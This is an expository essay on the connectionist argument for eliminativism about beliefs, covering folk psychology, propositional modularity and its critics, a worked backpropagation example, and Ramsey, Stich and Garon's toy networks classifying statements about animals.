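# Propositional modularity and the connectionist argument for eliminativism

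## Folk psychology, eliminativism and neural networks

The connectionist argument for eliminativism is an argument in the philosophy of mind about whether beliefs exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with artificial neural networks, could lead to eliminativism, here the claim that there are no beliefs, desires or similar states. If human memory works like a certain kind of network, they argued, then it lacks propositional modularity, roughly the separateness that common sense attributes to beliefs, and nothing in our heads corresponds to the word "belief". The argument is about people. Whether an artificial network could have beliefs is a different question, and answering one does not settle the other.

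### Beliefs and desires in everyday explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the everyday example of John, who goes to the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes that there is one in the refrigerator. Philosophers call this way of explaining and predicting what people do folk psychology, or commonsense psychology. John's belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. His belief is directed at the proposition that there is a beer in the refrigerator. His sister might hope that the same proposition is true, or doubt it, and she would then have a different attitude to it. A belief's effects depend on what it is about, so if John had believed that the beer was in the cellar, he would have gone downstairs.

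The explanation relies on a rough generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical one: someone who desires X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. Since Wilfrid Sellars proposed the idea in 1956, many philosophers have regarded folk psychology as a theory made up of such generalisations. Beliefs and desires are then the theory's posits, things nobody observes directly but that we suppose exist because they would explain what people do. Stich (1986), in *Leaving belief behind*, held that the word "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from its place in this commonsense theory. If so, a serious enough failure of the theory could leave the word with nothing to refer to.

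Not every philosopher agrees that folk psychology is a theory. Ramsey and colleagues assume that it is and refer the reader to others for the defence. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an eliminativist needs only the weaker premise that we have concepts of mental states and that these concepts attribute certain properties to the states. One can then ask whether anything has those properties.

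### When a new theory drops the things an old one spoke of

Everyone is an eliminativist about something. People once blamed local calamities on witches, but they gradually found better explanations for most of those events and concluded that there were no witches. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the classic statement of eliminativism about the mind, Churchland argues that commonsense psychology is a radically false theory, and that a completed neuroscience will displace the theory's principles and entities rather than smoothly reduce them to something neural.

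The argument for that conclusion has two steps. Ramsey and colleagues expect almost everyone to grant the first, that some better theory will replace folk psychology. Everyday wisdom about the mind is incomplete and probably wrong in places; otherwise, nobody would need experimental psychology.

The second step is much harder, since replacing a theory does not by itself abolish the things the theory was about. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about what the planets are and how they move. Nobody infers that Copernicus and Galileo showed Ptolemy's planets not to exist. Other old posits survive by reduction, as temperature did when physicists identified it with the mean kinetic energy of molecules. Ramsey and colleagues call a change of theory ontologically conservative when the new theory keeps the old entities or reduces them to its own, and ontologically radical when it does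 not. (The philosopher Steven Savitt introduced the distinction in 1974.)

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" uses caloric as its example of a radical theory change. In the late eighteenth century, Lavoisier held that heat was caused by caloric, an elastic fluid that penetrated bodies in proportion to their temperature. For many years researchers used this theory to explain what they observed and to make increasingly accurate predictions. The kinetic theory of heat then did better over a wider range of phenomena, without positing a fluid or laws for its flow, and physicists concluded that caloric did not exist. Chemists came to the same conclusion about phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies had once been thought to give off.

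Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that it was oxygen all along and their predecessors had been mistaken about some of its properties. Ramsey and colleagues admit that the philosophy of science has no general account of when a new theory should lead us to reject old posits rather than revise our beliefs about them. They think the best anyone can do is look at the old posits and ask whether the new theory contains anything with which to identify them. If its entities seem deeply and fundamentally different, the old posits should be eliminated. Ramsey and colleagues have no measure of how deep a difference is, and they call the verdict a "judgment call".

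Philosophers disagree about how much a theory must change before we should conclude that the things it posited don't exist. Paul Feyerabend was ready to suspect this after fairly small changes. William Lycan would give up large parts of what common sense holds about belief and still say that the word "belief" refers to some information-bearing inner state, whose nature psychology has yet to discover. Ramsey and colleagues reject both extremes, and object that Lycan's rule is so liberal that it would also let us keep phlogiston. The objection has force, but it doesn't settle where between the extremes the line falls. A critic can therefore accept everything Ramsey and colleagues claimed about networks in 1990 and still deny that beliefs should be eliminated as caloric was.

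### How a feed-forward network computes

A network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The sending unit raises the receiving unit's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In a feed-forward network, activation travels in one direction, from input units, whose activations encode what the network has to process, through one or more layers of hidden units, to output units, whose activations encode the result.

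Every hidden and output unit performs the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own called the bias. It then squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used a rule of this form, where the a's on the right are the incoming activations, the w's their weights and b the bias:

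x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A unit might have two inputs, with weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.5. If the incoming activations are 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the unit's activation is about 0.73. If the second input rises to 1, the total falls to −0.5 and the activation to about 0.38, because the second connection is inhibitory.

The weights do nearly all the work, so the practical problem is to find good ones. Backpropagation, the method that Rumelhart and colleagues described, begins with small random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input with the output that the modeller wants. A forward pass produces the network's actual output. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. A backward pass then works from the output layer towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find how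 much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally the procedure moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. Biases count as weights on an extra input that is always 1, so the same rule covers them.

Suppose that the unit above is an output unit and that it should give 1 for the inputs 1 and 0.5, but gives 0.731. One step with ε set to 1, a large value chosen to make the change easy to see, moves the weights to 2.053 and −2.974 and the bias to 0.553, which raises the output to 0.754. Training repeats such steps many times. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with just two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, and this took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows.

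They added that the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of learning in brains. This damages the 1990 argument less than it may seem, because that argument depends on how a trained network stores information, and a brain might come to store information in the same sort of way through a different learning process.

### Four terms for how networks encode information

The simplest code, which connectionists call localist, gives each item its own unit. A distributed representation spreads an item over many units or weights. One of the networks in the 1986 paper uses both. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on two family trees, one English and one Italian, broken into 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt so-and-so". In the input layer, each of the 24 people had their own unit. The next layer had only six units, so it represented Colin as a pattern of six values, and each unit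 helped to encode all 24 people. After training on 100 of the facts, the network also gave the right answers for the remaining four.

Superpositional storage is the corresponding idea for weights, in which each weight helps to encode many items. The worked example has this property. The training step used only the inputs 1 and 0.5, yet it also changed the unit's response to the inputs 1 and 1, from 0.378 to 0.409. That step could not change the first answer without changing the second, because both depend on the same three numbers. In a large network, training on one item can disturb the answers to many others, which later steps then have to correct.

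The remaining term, subsymbolic, describes a network whose single units do not stand for anything we have a word for. Distributed networks need not be subsymbolic. In the family-tree network, one of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes a model that is closer to subsymbolic, which turns English verbs into their past tense. It represents the word "go" as a large pattern over very fine features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". A phonetician can still describe that feature, though no speaker thinks in such terms. Ramsey and colleagues have in mind networks in which neither single hidden units nor small groups of them have any comfortable interpretation, even though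 the network as a whole encodes a set of propositions.

### From Stich's 1983 book to the conditional of 1990

Stich had been arguing against belief for some years. In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* he argued that a scientific psychology should not classify mental states by what they are about, because such a classification is vague, ignores differences that matter causally, and breaks down for very young children and the mentally ill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this falls short of eliminativism. Weeds exist even though botany has no use for the category. Stich recognised that more was needed to show that beliefs do not exist, and the computational psychology he favoured in 1983 still contained states rather like them. The stronger conclusion required an account of cognition in which nothing resembled a belief at any level of description.

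Smolensky challenged what he called the symbolic paradigm, the tradition of modelling thought as the manipulation of symbols that refer to things in the world, much as words do. He proposed that in intuitive thinking, which covers perception, fluent speech and practically all skilled performance, complex patterns of activity over many units carry the meaning of our conscious concepts, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. In his view, complete, formal and precise descriptions of this process would generally be workable only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be approximations, related to the unit-level descriptions roughly as Newtonian mechanics is to quantum mechanics.

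One of the commentaries printed with the article was Stich's *From connectionism to eliminativism*. Stich wrote that if models like Smolensky's succeeded across a broad range of psychology, both folk psychology and much theorising in the symbolic paradigm would be false, and the things they posit would not exist. For lack of space, he argued only for the claim about symbolic theories. When someone who believed that a hippie touched a debutante comes to think that he did not, a symbolic model records the change by attaching a negation to an otherwise unchanged stored structure. Retraining a network to answer "no" instead of "yes" changes weights throughout it, and in general no stable cluster of elements represents the proposition both before and after. Stich concluded that mental symbols are related to network elements as caloric is related to molecular motion.

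Smolensky replied that, whatever became of the caloric fluid, the kinetic theory is science's most spectacular case of a lower-level theory vindicating and refining a higher-level one, thermodynamics. This seems historically right, but it doesn't refute Stich's point, because thermodynamics survived and caloric did not. The two disagreed about whether symbols are more like temperature or more like caloric. Smolensky expected symbols to lose the hard, stable existence that the symbolic tradition gave them and to survive as something more abstract that emerges from the units.

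Two years later Stich, writing with Ramsey and Garon, took up the half of the argument he had postponed, using two small networks as illustrations. They argue that if a certain family of connectionist hypotheses about human belief and memory turns out to be right, then eliminativism about propositional attitudes is right too. The networks in this family must store information in a widely distributed way, have subsymbolic hidden units, and be intended as models of cognition itself, not of the mechanism that implements it. The last restriction is needed because neurons might implement a symbolic memory in the way that a computer's circuits implement a word-processing program, and beliefs could then still exist at the level of the program. The argument therefore applies only to networks offered as alternatives to the symbolic model.

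Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued only that if certain connectionist hypotheses about human memory are right, then there are no beliefs. They wrote that it was too early to tell how these hypotheses would fare, and they did not argue for them. A reader who accepts the hypotheses can conclude that there are no beliefs, while one who finds that conclusion preposterous can instead conclude that human memory is not a network of this kind. Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two prominent critics of connectionism, might welcome the argument because it could be used against such models.

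The conditional form also lets Ramsey and colleagues answer the objection that networks like theirs are poor models of human memory. They reply that a conditional with a false antecedent is true, so they would win by default. But a conditional that is true only because its antecedent is false establishes nothing about belief. Their thesis is interesting because it claims a link between antecedent and consequent, namely that a memory of this kind, if people had one, would contain nothing that could count as a belief.

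## What common sense is said to require of beliefs

A network can lack beliefs only if something must have certain properties to count as a belief. Ramsey and colleagues therefore need a description of what people ordinarily take beliefs to be, specific enough for a network to fail to fit it. They offer propositional modularity, the thesis that propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, and causally active in producing other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour. (The name comes from Stich's 1983 book. Jerry Fodor's better-known modularity of mind is a different idea, about specialised faculties such as vision.)

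The thesis is a description of what people take beliefs to be, so it could be correct even if there are no beliefs, just as it is correct that witches are supposed to have magical powers. Critics of the thesis therefore have to show that ordinary people are not committed to it, meaning that our everyday explanations of one another could be true even if the thesis were false of what goes on in our heads. They don't have to prove that beliefs exist or say anything about networks.

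### Contents and projectable predicates

Calling beliefs semantically interpretable means that each has a content, which can be true or false, and that we expect its causes and effects to depend on that content. Ramsey and colleagues give three everyday generalisations that identify beliefs only by their content. People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. People who think that mountain snow will delay the train, and who then learn that it has snowed there, typically conclude that the train will be late. English speakers who say "There is a cat in the yard" typically believe that there is a cat in the yard.

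Ramsey and colleagues infer that we treat "believes that the train is late" as a projectable predicate, one fit for use in lawlike generalisations. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect the next piece to do so. But if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the next man is, and several more third sons would look like coincidence. Pieces of copper form a real kind, whose members have more in common than anyone has yet checked, while the men in a room are an arbitrary collection.

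We expect most people who believe that the train is late to stop hurrying to the station, even if they have little else in common. Memory researchers have likewise taken it to be a lawlike fact about memory that a person who hears that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember that the policeman arrested the hippie. They thereby treat everyone who remembers this as belonging to one psychological kind, however much these people differ otherwise.

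Few critics dispute that beliefs have contents. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that content is essential to common sense and that the other parts of propositional modularity are more dispensable. Most of the dispute is about functional discreteness, the idea that beliefs can be gained, lost or used one at a time.

### Henry forgets where the keys are

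Ramsey and colleagues consider a story in which Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. They think this story makes perfect sense to us and therefore shows that we take beliefs to be things a person can lose one at a time.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon don't claim that beliefs are independent of one another. Someone who knew nothing about cars or refrigerators could not believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. When a man named Henry first hears that the keys are there, he may or may not also conclude that they are not in his jacket pocket. He may even have believed for a long time that they are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that such absent-mindedness is common in literature and in life, and is sometimes disastrous.

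Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, doubts that anyone can lose just one belief. In her version, when Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We ordinarily count these as further beliefs. Similarly, Henry can hardly forget where the keys are and still believe that there are keys of some sort in the refrigerator.

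This corrects the wording of the thesis more than its substance, and Egan goes on to grant that folk psychology is committed to "something like" propositional modularity. The thesis could instead say that Henry can lose a small cluster of beliefs that are held or lost together, and keep the rest. A memory would still violate this weaker requirement if forgetting about the phone always changed what Henry believed about trains and dogs.

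### Alice, Clouseau and individual efficacy

Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either desire, with its matching belief, would be enough to make her go to the office, and she goes. Ramsey and colleagues hold that common sense allows for either pair, or both, to have caused her to go, and that which did is an empirical question. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant. In that case she still wanted to send e-mails, but that desire did not cause her to go, though it might have if she had had nothing to discuss with him.

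Their other example involves an inference instead of an action. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and to have come back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. Stich later spelled out in *Do True Believers Exist?* that common sense seems to allow three possibilities. Either the belief about the train or the belief about the hotel may have been more salient and led to the inference on its own, or both may have contributed.

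Both examples rely on what Stich, following the philosopher Andy Clark, calls the principle of individual efficacy. According to this principle, it typically makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a causal role on a particular occasion, and the question typically has a determinate answer. Such questions can matter a great deal. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Lincoln may well have had both the desire and the belief, but a historian who asks why he signed wants to know which of them led him to do it.

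Henry's case is about how a memory stores beliefs, while Alice's and Clouseau's are about how it uses them, and a memory could satisfy one requirement without the other. For example, an archive might let a clerk remove any single file but require the clerk to combine the contents of all the files to answer any enquiry. The archive could lose one item at a time, as Henry does. But no file could be idle while the clerk answered an enquiry, whereas Clouseau's belief about the hotel may have been idle.

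Psychologists had built models that satisfy both requirements. According to Ramsey and colleagues, nearly all models of propositional memory before connectionism, apart from those of the behaviourists, were compatible with propositional modularity. Some stored beliefs as sentence-like strings of symbols, and others as production rules, which tell a system what to do under given conditions. In a semantic network, such as those of Allan Collins and Ross Quillian, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition and leave the others unchanged. Answering a question sends activation along some links and not others, so a search might end without reaching the proposition that cats have paws. These models show that propositional modularity is coherent and that psychologists found it natural, but not that ordinary people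 are committed to it.

It is hard to establish what ordinary people are committed to, because nobody has written folk psychology down. Stich and Ravenscroft remark that your neighbour would not know what you meant if you asked her to set out the theory of mind she has taught her children. Many philosophers suppose that the theory is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, and try to reconstruct it from what people say and predict. Stich and Ravenscroft add that philosophers have used "folk psychology" for several different things, some of which make no claims and so cannot be false. The stories about Henry, Alice and Clouseau are evidence of what we find it sensible to say, but a critic can accept that evidence and still ask how much it implies about what happens inside people's heads.

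### Egan's minimalist reading

Egan thinks that folk psychology implies very little about the structure of beliefs. She accepts that it is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour, made up of generalisations. One is that a person who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, will come to believe q, other things being equal. Another is that a person who fears something does not want it to happen, other things being equal. Such generalisations describe beliefs, desires and fears by their typical causes and effects. They don't specify how a brain or a computation realises these states, or require each belief to be a separate structure. Egan calls this the minimalist reading of folk psychology.

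In support, Egan points out that people agree remarkably well about who believes what, although they have widely different ideas, or none, about what beliefs are made of. The way they attribute beliefs would not change if beliefs turned out to be separate computational states, large-scale neural structures or "some sort of mysterious soulstuff". She also cites children, who have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven. She knows of nothing to suggest that by then they think that causes of behaviour must be realised by discrete structures.

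The evidence about children is weaker than it looks, because people can be committed to a claim without having an opinion about it, if what they say would make no sense otherwise. A six-year-old who says that her brother went to the kitchen for the biscuits and not for the milk draws the same distinction as in Alice's case, whatever she thinks about brains. Egan could agree, because on her reading folk psychology gives different beliefs different causal roles. She denies only that separate roles require separate structures, and argues that a state can be discrete in one theory even when the lower-level theory has no discrete counterpart for it.

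Minimalism would be of little interest if no discovery could conflict with it. Egan answers with what she calls the autonomy condition, which requires that no outside agent controls the person's movements and speech. A robot that Martian scientists operated by remote control, for example, might behave exactly like a human being. Folk psychology would predict its behaviour well, but the robot's own beliefs and desires would not cause that behaviour. Egan suggests that courts reason in a similar way. They would not convict someone of murder who had clearly killed under hypnosis, and would be more likely to blame the hypnotist. So folk psychology could turn out to be false, but almost nothing short of a fantastic discovery would clearly show this, and finding that the brain is a distributed network would not.

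Alice's case is more demanding than the Martian one. She might have the same desires on two mornings, but go to the office on one only because she wants to see her assistant, and on the other only because she wants to send e-mail. If desires are inner causes, something in Alice must differ between the two mornings. A minimalist need not say what the difference is, or hold that it is a difference between two separate structures. But a description of Alice's brain that ruled out any such difference would be a problem even for Egan.

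### How much machinery common sense implies

Martin Davies, another philosopher who drew an eliminativist conclusion from connectionism, thought that common sense requires more of the mind than Ramsey and colleagues had claimed. Suppose you learn that Oscar is a bachelor and infer that he is unmarried, and later infer the same about Elmer. Davies holds that common sense traces both inferences to a single capacity, your mastery of the concept of a bachelor. He takes this to mean that a single inner state must underlie both inferences. Distributed networks typically contain no such state, so creatures with such networks for minds would not have beliefs.

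Egan accepts that there is a single capacity but denies that common sense includes any view of what realises it. She remarks that, as far as ordinary people's views go, mastering a concept might consist in mentally grasping an object in Plato's heaven. She suspects that Davies took the further requirement from the computational theory of mind, which had become the standard view among philosophers over the previous twenty years.

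Bogdan makes a similar diagnosis and extends it to propositional modularity as a whole. The term covers claims of different strengths about cognitive architecture (the basic components of mental representations and the programs that handle them). On the weakest, implementational reading, something in the head implements our beliefs, as exchanges of paper implement exchanges of money. The head need not contain anything modular, just as the paper need not share the properties of money. On a sentential reading, each belief is a separate unit in the head, like a sentence whose inner structure we ignore. On the most demanding reading, which Bogdan calls syntactic modularity, these units also have parts, like the words of a sentence, and the arrangement of the parts explains what the units do.

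Bogdan then argues that common sense may well be committed to the implementational reading, but that this commitment is too slight for connectionism to refute. Connectionism might refute the stronger readings, he says, but nobody has shown that common sense is committed to them. He regards the sentential reading as unstable because it does not explain how a belief's meaning could affect what the belief causes. How we describe a belief also depends on the belief's parts. Even if the butler is the countess's nephew, Clouseau can believe that the butler is lying without believing that the countess's nephew is lying. Bogdan concludes that anyone who credits common sense with a serious view of architecture should credit it with syntactic modularity, and he examines three kinds of evidence for this.

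Bogdan argues that the concept of a thinker provides no such evidence. If an animal appears to deliberate and choose, we are inclined to count it as a thinker without knowing or caring how it does these things. Introspection provides no better evidence. When Bogdan attends to his own spontaneous thinking, he finds mostly loose associations among half-formed ideas, which would favour connectionism, if anything. The orderly, sentence-like thoughts we find when we talk to ourselves are outputs of the mind and don't reveal the mechanism that produced them.

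The grammar of a sentence that attributes a belief is a poor guide to the structure of the state it describes. Bogdan can truly say that David believes that the sand is hot whether David is an English speaker, a speaker of another language, a small child or a chimpanzee. He can also say that a woman on the shore saw the boat, or that she saw that it was a boat, and nobody supposes that she has one visual system for objects and another for facts.

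All this is strong evidence against syntactic modularity, but Ramsey and colleagues never claimed that beliefs have parts. They need only the claim that whole beliefs can be gained, lost and have effects separately. Bogdan says that his conclusions cover weaker readings too, but his cases of the hot sand and the boat don't bear on whether one belief can have an effect while another has none. He comes closest to this question when he suggests that, in predicting that David will keep off the beach, he may simply be extrapolating from past experience, and that the causal roles we assign to beliefs may not be meant to trace actual causal paths in David's mind.

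This fits David better than it fits Clouseau. Clouseau reaches the same conclusion whether he reasons from his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, and we would make the same prediction in either case. If it still makes sense to ask which belief he reasoned from, the question seems to be about the path of reasoning itself. Bogdan must either deny this or accept that common sense requires a little more of cognitive architecture than his title suggests.

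### Reasons without discrete causes

Egan, like Ramsey and colleagues, assumes that to explain an action by beliefs and desires is to give its causes. Scott Sehon questions this assumption. Walden's *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's 2005 book of the same title, uses an example from Homer. Telemachus travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father, Odysseus, and believed that he could do so by talking to Menelaus. On the usual view, this explanation is causal, like an explanation of why a dam burst. In his dissertation, *Action Explanation and the Nature of Mental States* (1994), Sehon argues instead for a teleological account, on which we explain an action by giving its purpose, as when we say that Telemachus went to Sparta in order to find his father. Sehon also denies that our everyday practice of explaining actions is a proto-scientific theory that posits mental states.

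Sehon agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that if certain connectionist models are right, mental states are not functionally discrete causes of behaviour. He adds that our everyday practice does not commit us to rejecting those models. It follows that the practice does not commit us to identifying mental states with functionally discrete causes. Sehon goes further and concludes that the practice is not committed to causal explanation at all. Egan would reject this step because she thinks a belief can be a cause without being a discrete structure. Stoutland also resists the conclusion in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, arguing that many everyday explanations of action are causal, though in a different sense from the explanations of physical science.

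Cases like Alice's are the standard difficulty for accounts of this kind. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He argued that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. Anyone who rejects his answer needs another way to distinguish the purpose Alice acted on from the one she merely had.

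The rest of her behaviour may indicate why she came. If she goes straight to her assistant's desk, talks to him for an hour and leaves without touching her computer, it is reasonable to say that she came to see him. Clouseau's later behaviour may not help in the same way, because he could announce that the butler is lying and never think about the hotel or the train again. A teleological account might then have to say that there is no fact about which belief he reasoned from, although common sense is supposed to expect one.

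### What psychologists have found

Much of this dispute is about how people think of beliefs, which psychologists could investigate. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, reviews the psychological research and finds no evidence that people regard beliefs as inner causes in the relevant sense. The review relies on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation. An action depends on a belief if it would not have happened without the belief. A belief produces an action if it is part of the mechanism that brings the action about. For example, Curry's niece would not have confessed to her mother if she had not believed that her mother loved her unconditionally, so her confession depended on that belief. Someone can explain the confession this way without thinking that the belief was part of the mechanism that produced it.

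By about age four, most children can explicitly distinguish another person's false belief from what they themselves know to be true. Children who pass tests of this ability also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. Curry observes that this connects belief with dependence at least as closely as with production, and knows of no experiment in this field designed to test whether adults think of beliefs as causes that produce their effects.

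Research on how people explain behaviour is more informative. In studies from Henry Wellman's laboratory, about 70 per cent of young children's "why" questions were about actions. Preschoolers gave physical explanations almost only for movements with physical causes, such as being blown by the wind, while nearly all their explanations of intended actions referred to states such as beliefs and desires. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional adults judged a behaviour to be, the more likely they were to explain it by the person's reasons. They also rated behaviour as more intentional after reading such an explanation.

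Curry thinks that these results fit the view of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true in many situations. Daniel Dennett likewise treats belief as a pattern in behaviour. But we would also expect these results if people thought of reasons as a special kind of inner cause, and Egan cites research in the same field as evidence that they do. None of these findings concerns a person with two sufficient reasons, the case where the rival views differ most. A Ryleian, like Sehon, would have to find the difference between Alice's two mornings in some wider pattern in her life.

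Other experiments bear on whether "believes that p" picks out a single kind. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, ran three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. In the first, each of the 383 participants whose answers they analysed read one of eight short stories. One pair of stories was about Adam, who hears that his old friend John stole money from a charity but believes that John didn't. In one version, Adam bases this belief on what he knows of John and would accept strong evidence of guilt. In the other, he believes it out of loyalty, and strong evidence would hardly change his mind.

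Participants who read about a belief of the loyal kind had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing "believes" over "thinks" to complete the last sentence. Their odds of saying that the character "decided to believe" the claim, rather than "decided whether to believe" it, were about 2.7 times as high, and their odds of saying that it would be unnatural to express the belief as a probability were about 1.7 times as high. The two groups did not differ significantly in how certain they thought the character was, and all three effects remained after the researchers adjusted for certainty.

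The second study reversed the direction of inference. Its 723 participants read about two people who agreed on a claim, such as that there is alien life on Earth, but one said "I think" and the other said "I believe". Participants thought the person who said "I think" was more likely to change their mind in the light of evidence. In the third study, participants also predicted different behaviour from the two kinds of believer. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri had earlier offered evidence for a similar distinction, between thin and thick belief, in *Belief through Thick and Thin*.

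If people expect different things of two people who believe the same thing with equal certainty, then "believes that John is innocent" supports fewer predictions than Ramsey and colleagues assumed. The predicate can still be projectable, because a real kind can have subkinds. Copper and iron differ in many ways, but "is a metal" is still a useful predicate. The participants also chose between answers supplied by the researchers, so the results show that people can draw the distinction when prompted, but not that they always rely on it. The findings complicate the claim that everyone who believes p belongs to one psychological kind, but they don't bear on functional discreteness or individual efficacy.

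### Clark's middle position

Clark accepts individual efficacy and rejects propositional modularity. According to Stich, who replied to him in the same symposium, Clark holds that a true believer must grasp the concepts we use to describe their beliefs and have a conscious mental life. Stich also takes him to require that we can say whether a particular belief was a cause of a particular piece of behaviour. Clark does not require each belief to be a separate state of the believer's memory, because he thinks we can settle which belief was the cause by asking what the person would have done without it.

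This view is attractive because it keeps the claim that Alice acted on one desire and not the other, and we are more confident of that than of any view about how her brain stores desires. But rejecting modularity does not by itself protect Clark from the eliminativist argument. In Stich's restatement, propositional modularity entails individual efficacy, which distributed networks are supposed to violate. Ramsey and colleagues could therefore give up modularity and base their argument on individual efficacy, which Clark accepts. Clark has to show that when a network stores the beliefs about the hotel and the train in the same weights, there can still be a fact about which of them led Clouseau to his conclusion.

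## The two small networks and the argument built on them

According to Ramsey and colleagues, nothing in a distributed network could settle which of Clouseau's beliefs he reasoned from. To show why, they built two small networks that each classify simple statements about animals as true or false.

### Network A

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input unit connects to every hidden unit, which makes 64 weights, and each hidden unit connects to the output unit, which adds four more. The hidden and output units also have one bias each, so the network has 73 adjustable numbers in total. These numbers hold everything the network stores about 16 propositions, ten true and six false.

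Each input is a row of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits encode the subject and the last eight the predicate, as in these examples:

| Proposition | Subject | Predicate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 | true |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | false |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
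| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, counting an output near 1 as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They admit that the network is a toy, built to illustrate a way of storing information.

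Three subjects and seven predicates make 21 possible propositions, so the training set of 16 left out five. Ramsey and colleagues report results for two of the five. The network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They mention this because critics had complained that such networks cannot generalise beyond their training data.

Any two of the three subject codes share only their first two ones, so nothing in the input marks cats as more like dogs than like fish. Network A had to learn that from the examples. The predicate codes are more informative. Those for scales, fins and gills each have two ones, while those for fur, paws and legs have four and the one for fleas has six. A network could therefore get all 16 propositions and the two new ones right by following one rule: for fish, answer "true" if the predicate has just two ones, and for dogs and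 cats, answer "true" if it has more. The codes don't show whether Network A came to work this way, but if it did, it would be odd to describe it as storing 16 separate pieces of information.

### Why the network needs hidden units

A network with no hidden units could not learn these propositions, however long its training lasted. Its output unit would add up the weights from the active subject units, the weights from the active predicate units and its bias. The total would always have the form

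x = S + P + b

where S depends only on the subject and P only on the predicate. With the squeezing function described earlier, an output above 0.9 requires a total above about 2.2, and an output below 0.1 requires a total below about −2.2.

Now take the propositions about legs and scales. For dogs, the network must accept legs and reject scales:

S(dogs) + P(legs) + b > 2.2

S(dogs) + P(scales) + b < −2.2

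Subtracting the second line from the first shows that P(legs) must exceed P(scales) by more than 4.4. For fish, the network must accept scales and reject legs:

S(fish) + P(scales) + b > 2.2

S(fish) + P(legs) + b < −2.2

By the same subtraction, P(scales) must exceed P(legs) by more than 4.4. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements. Looser thresholds wouldn't help, because legs would still have to score higher than scales for dogs and lower for fish.

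Hidden units solve the problem because each one squeezes its total before passing it on, which lets the effect of a predicate depend on the subject. If the weights from the "fish" units push a hidden unit's total far below zero, the unit stays near 0 whatever the predicate is. With "dogs" as the subject, the same unit may respond strongly to the difference between legs and scales.

Two hidden units would be enough for the task. One could switch on only for fish with a predicate containing two ones, and the other only for dogs or cats with a predicate containing more than two. Both units would be easy to interpret, so the task doesn't require uninterpretable hidden units. If Network A's hidden units are hard to interpret, this is because of the weights that training happened to produce.

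### Adding "Fish have eggs"

Network B has the same design as Network A, and Ramsey and colleagues trained it in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". They then ask where in Network B the extra proposition is. This question is easy to answer for a semantic network, where every proposition has its own node. They draw a fragment of one twice, the second time with only one proposition missing. Networks A and B, however, differ in many weights and biases throughout, and no particular difference corresponds to "Fish have eggs".

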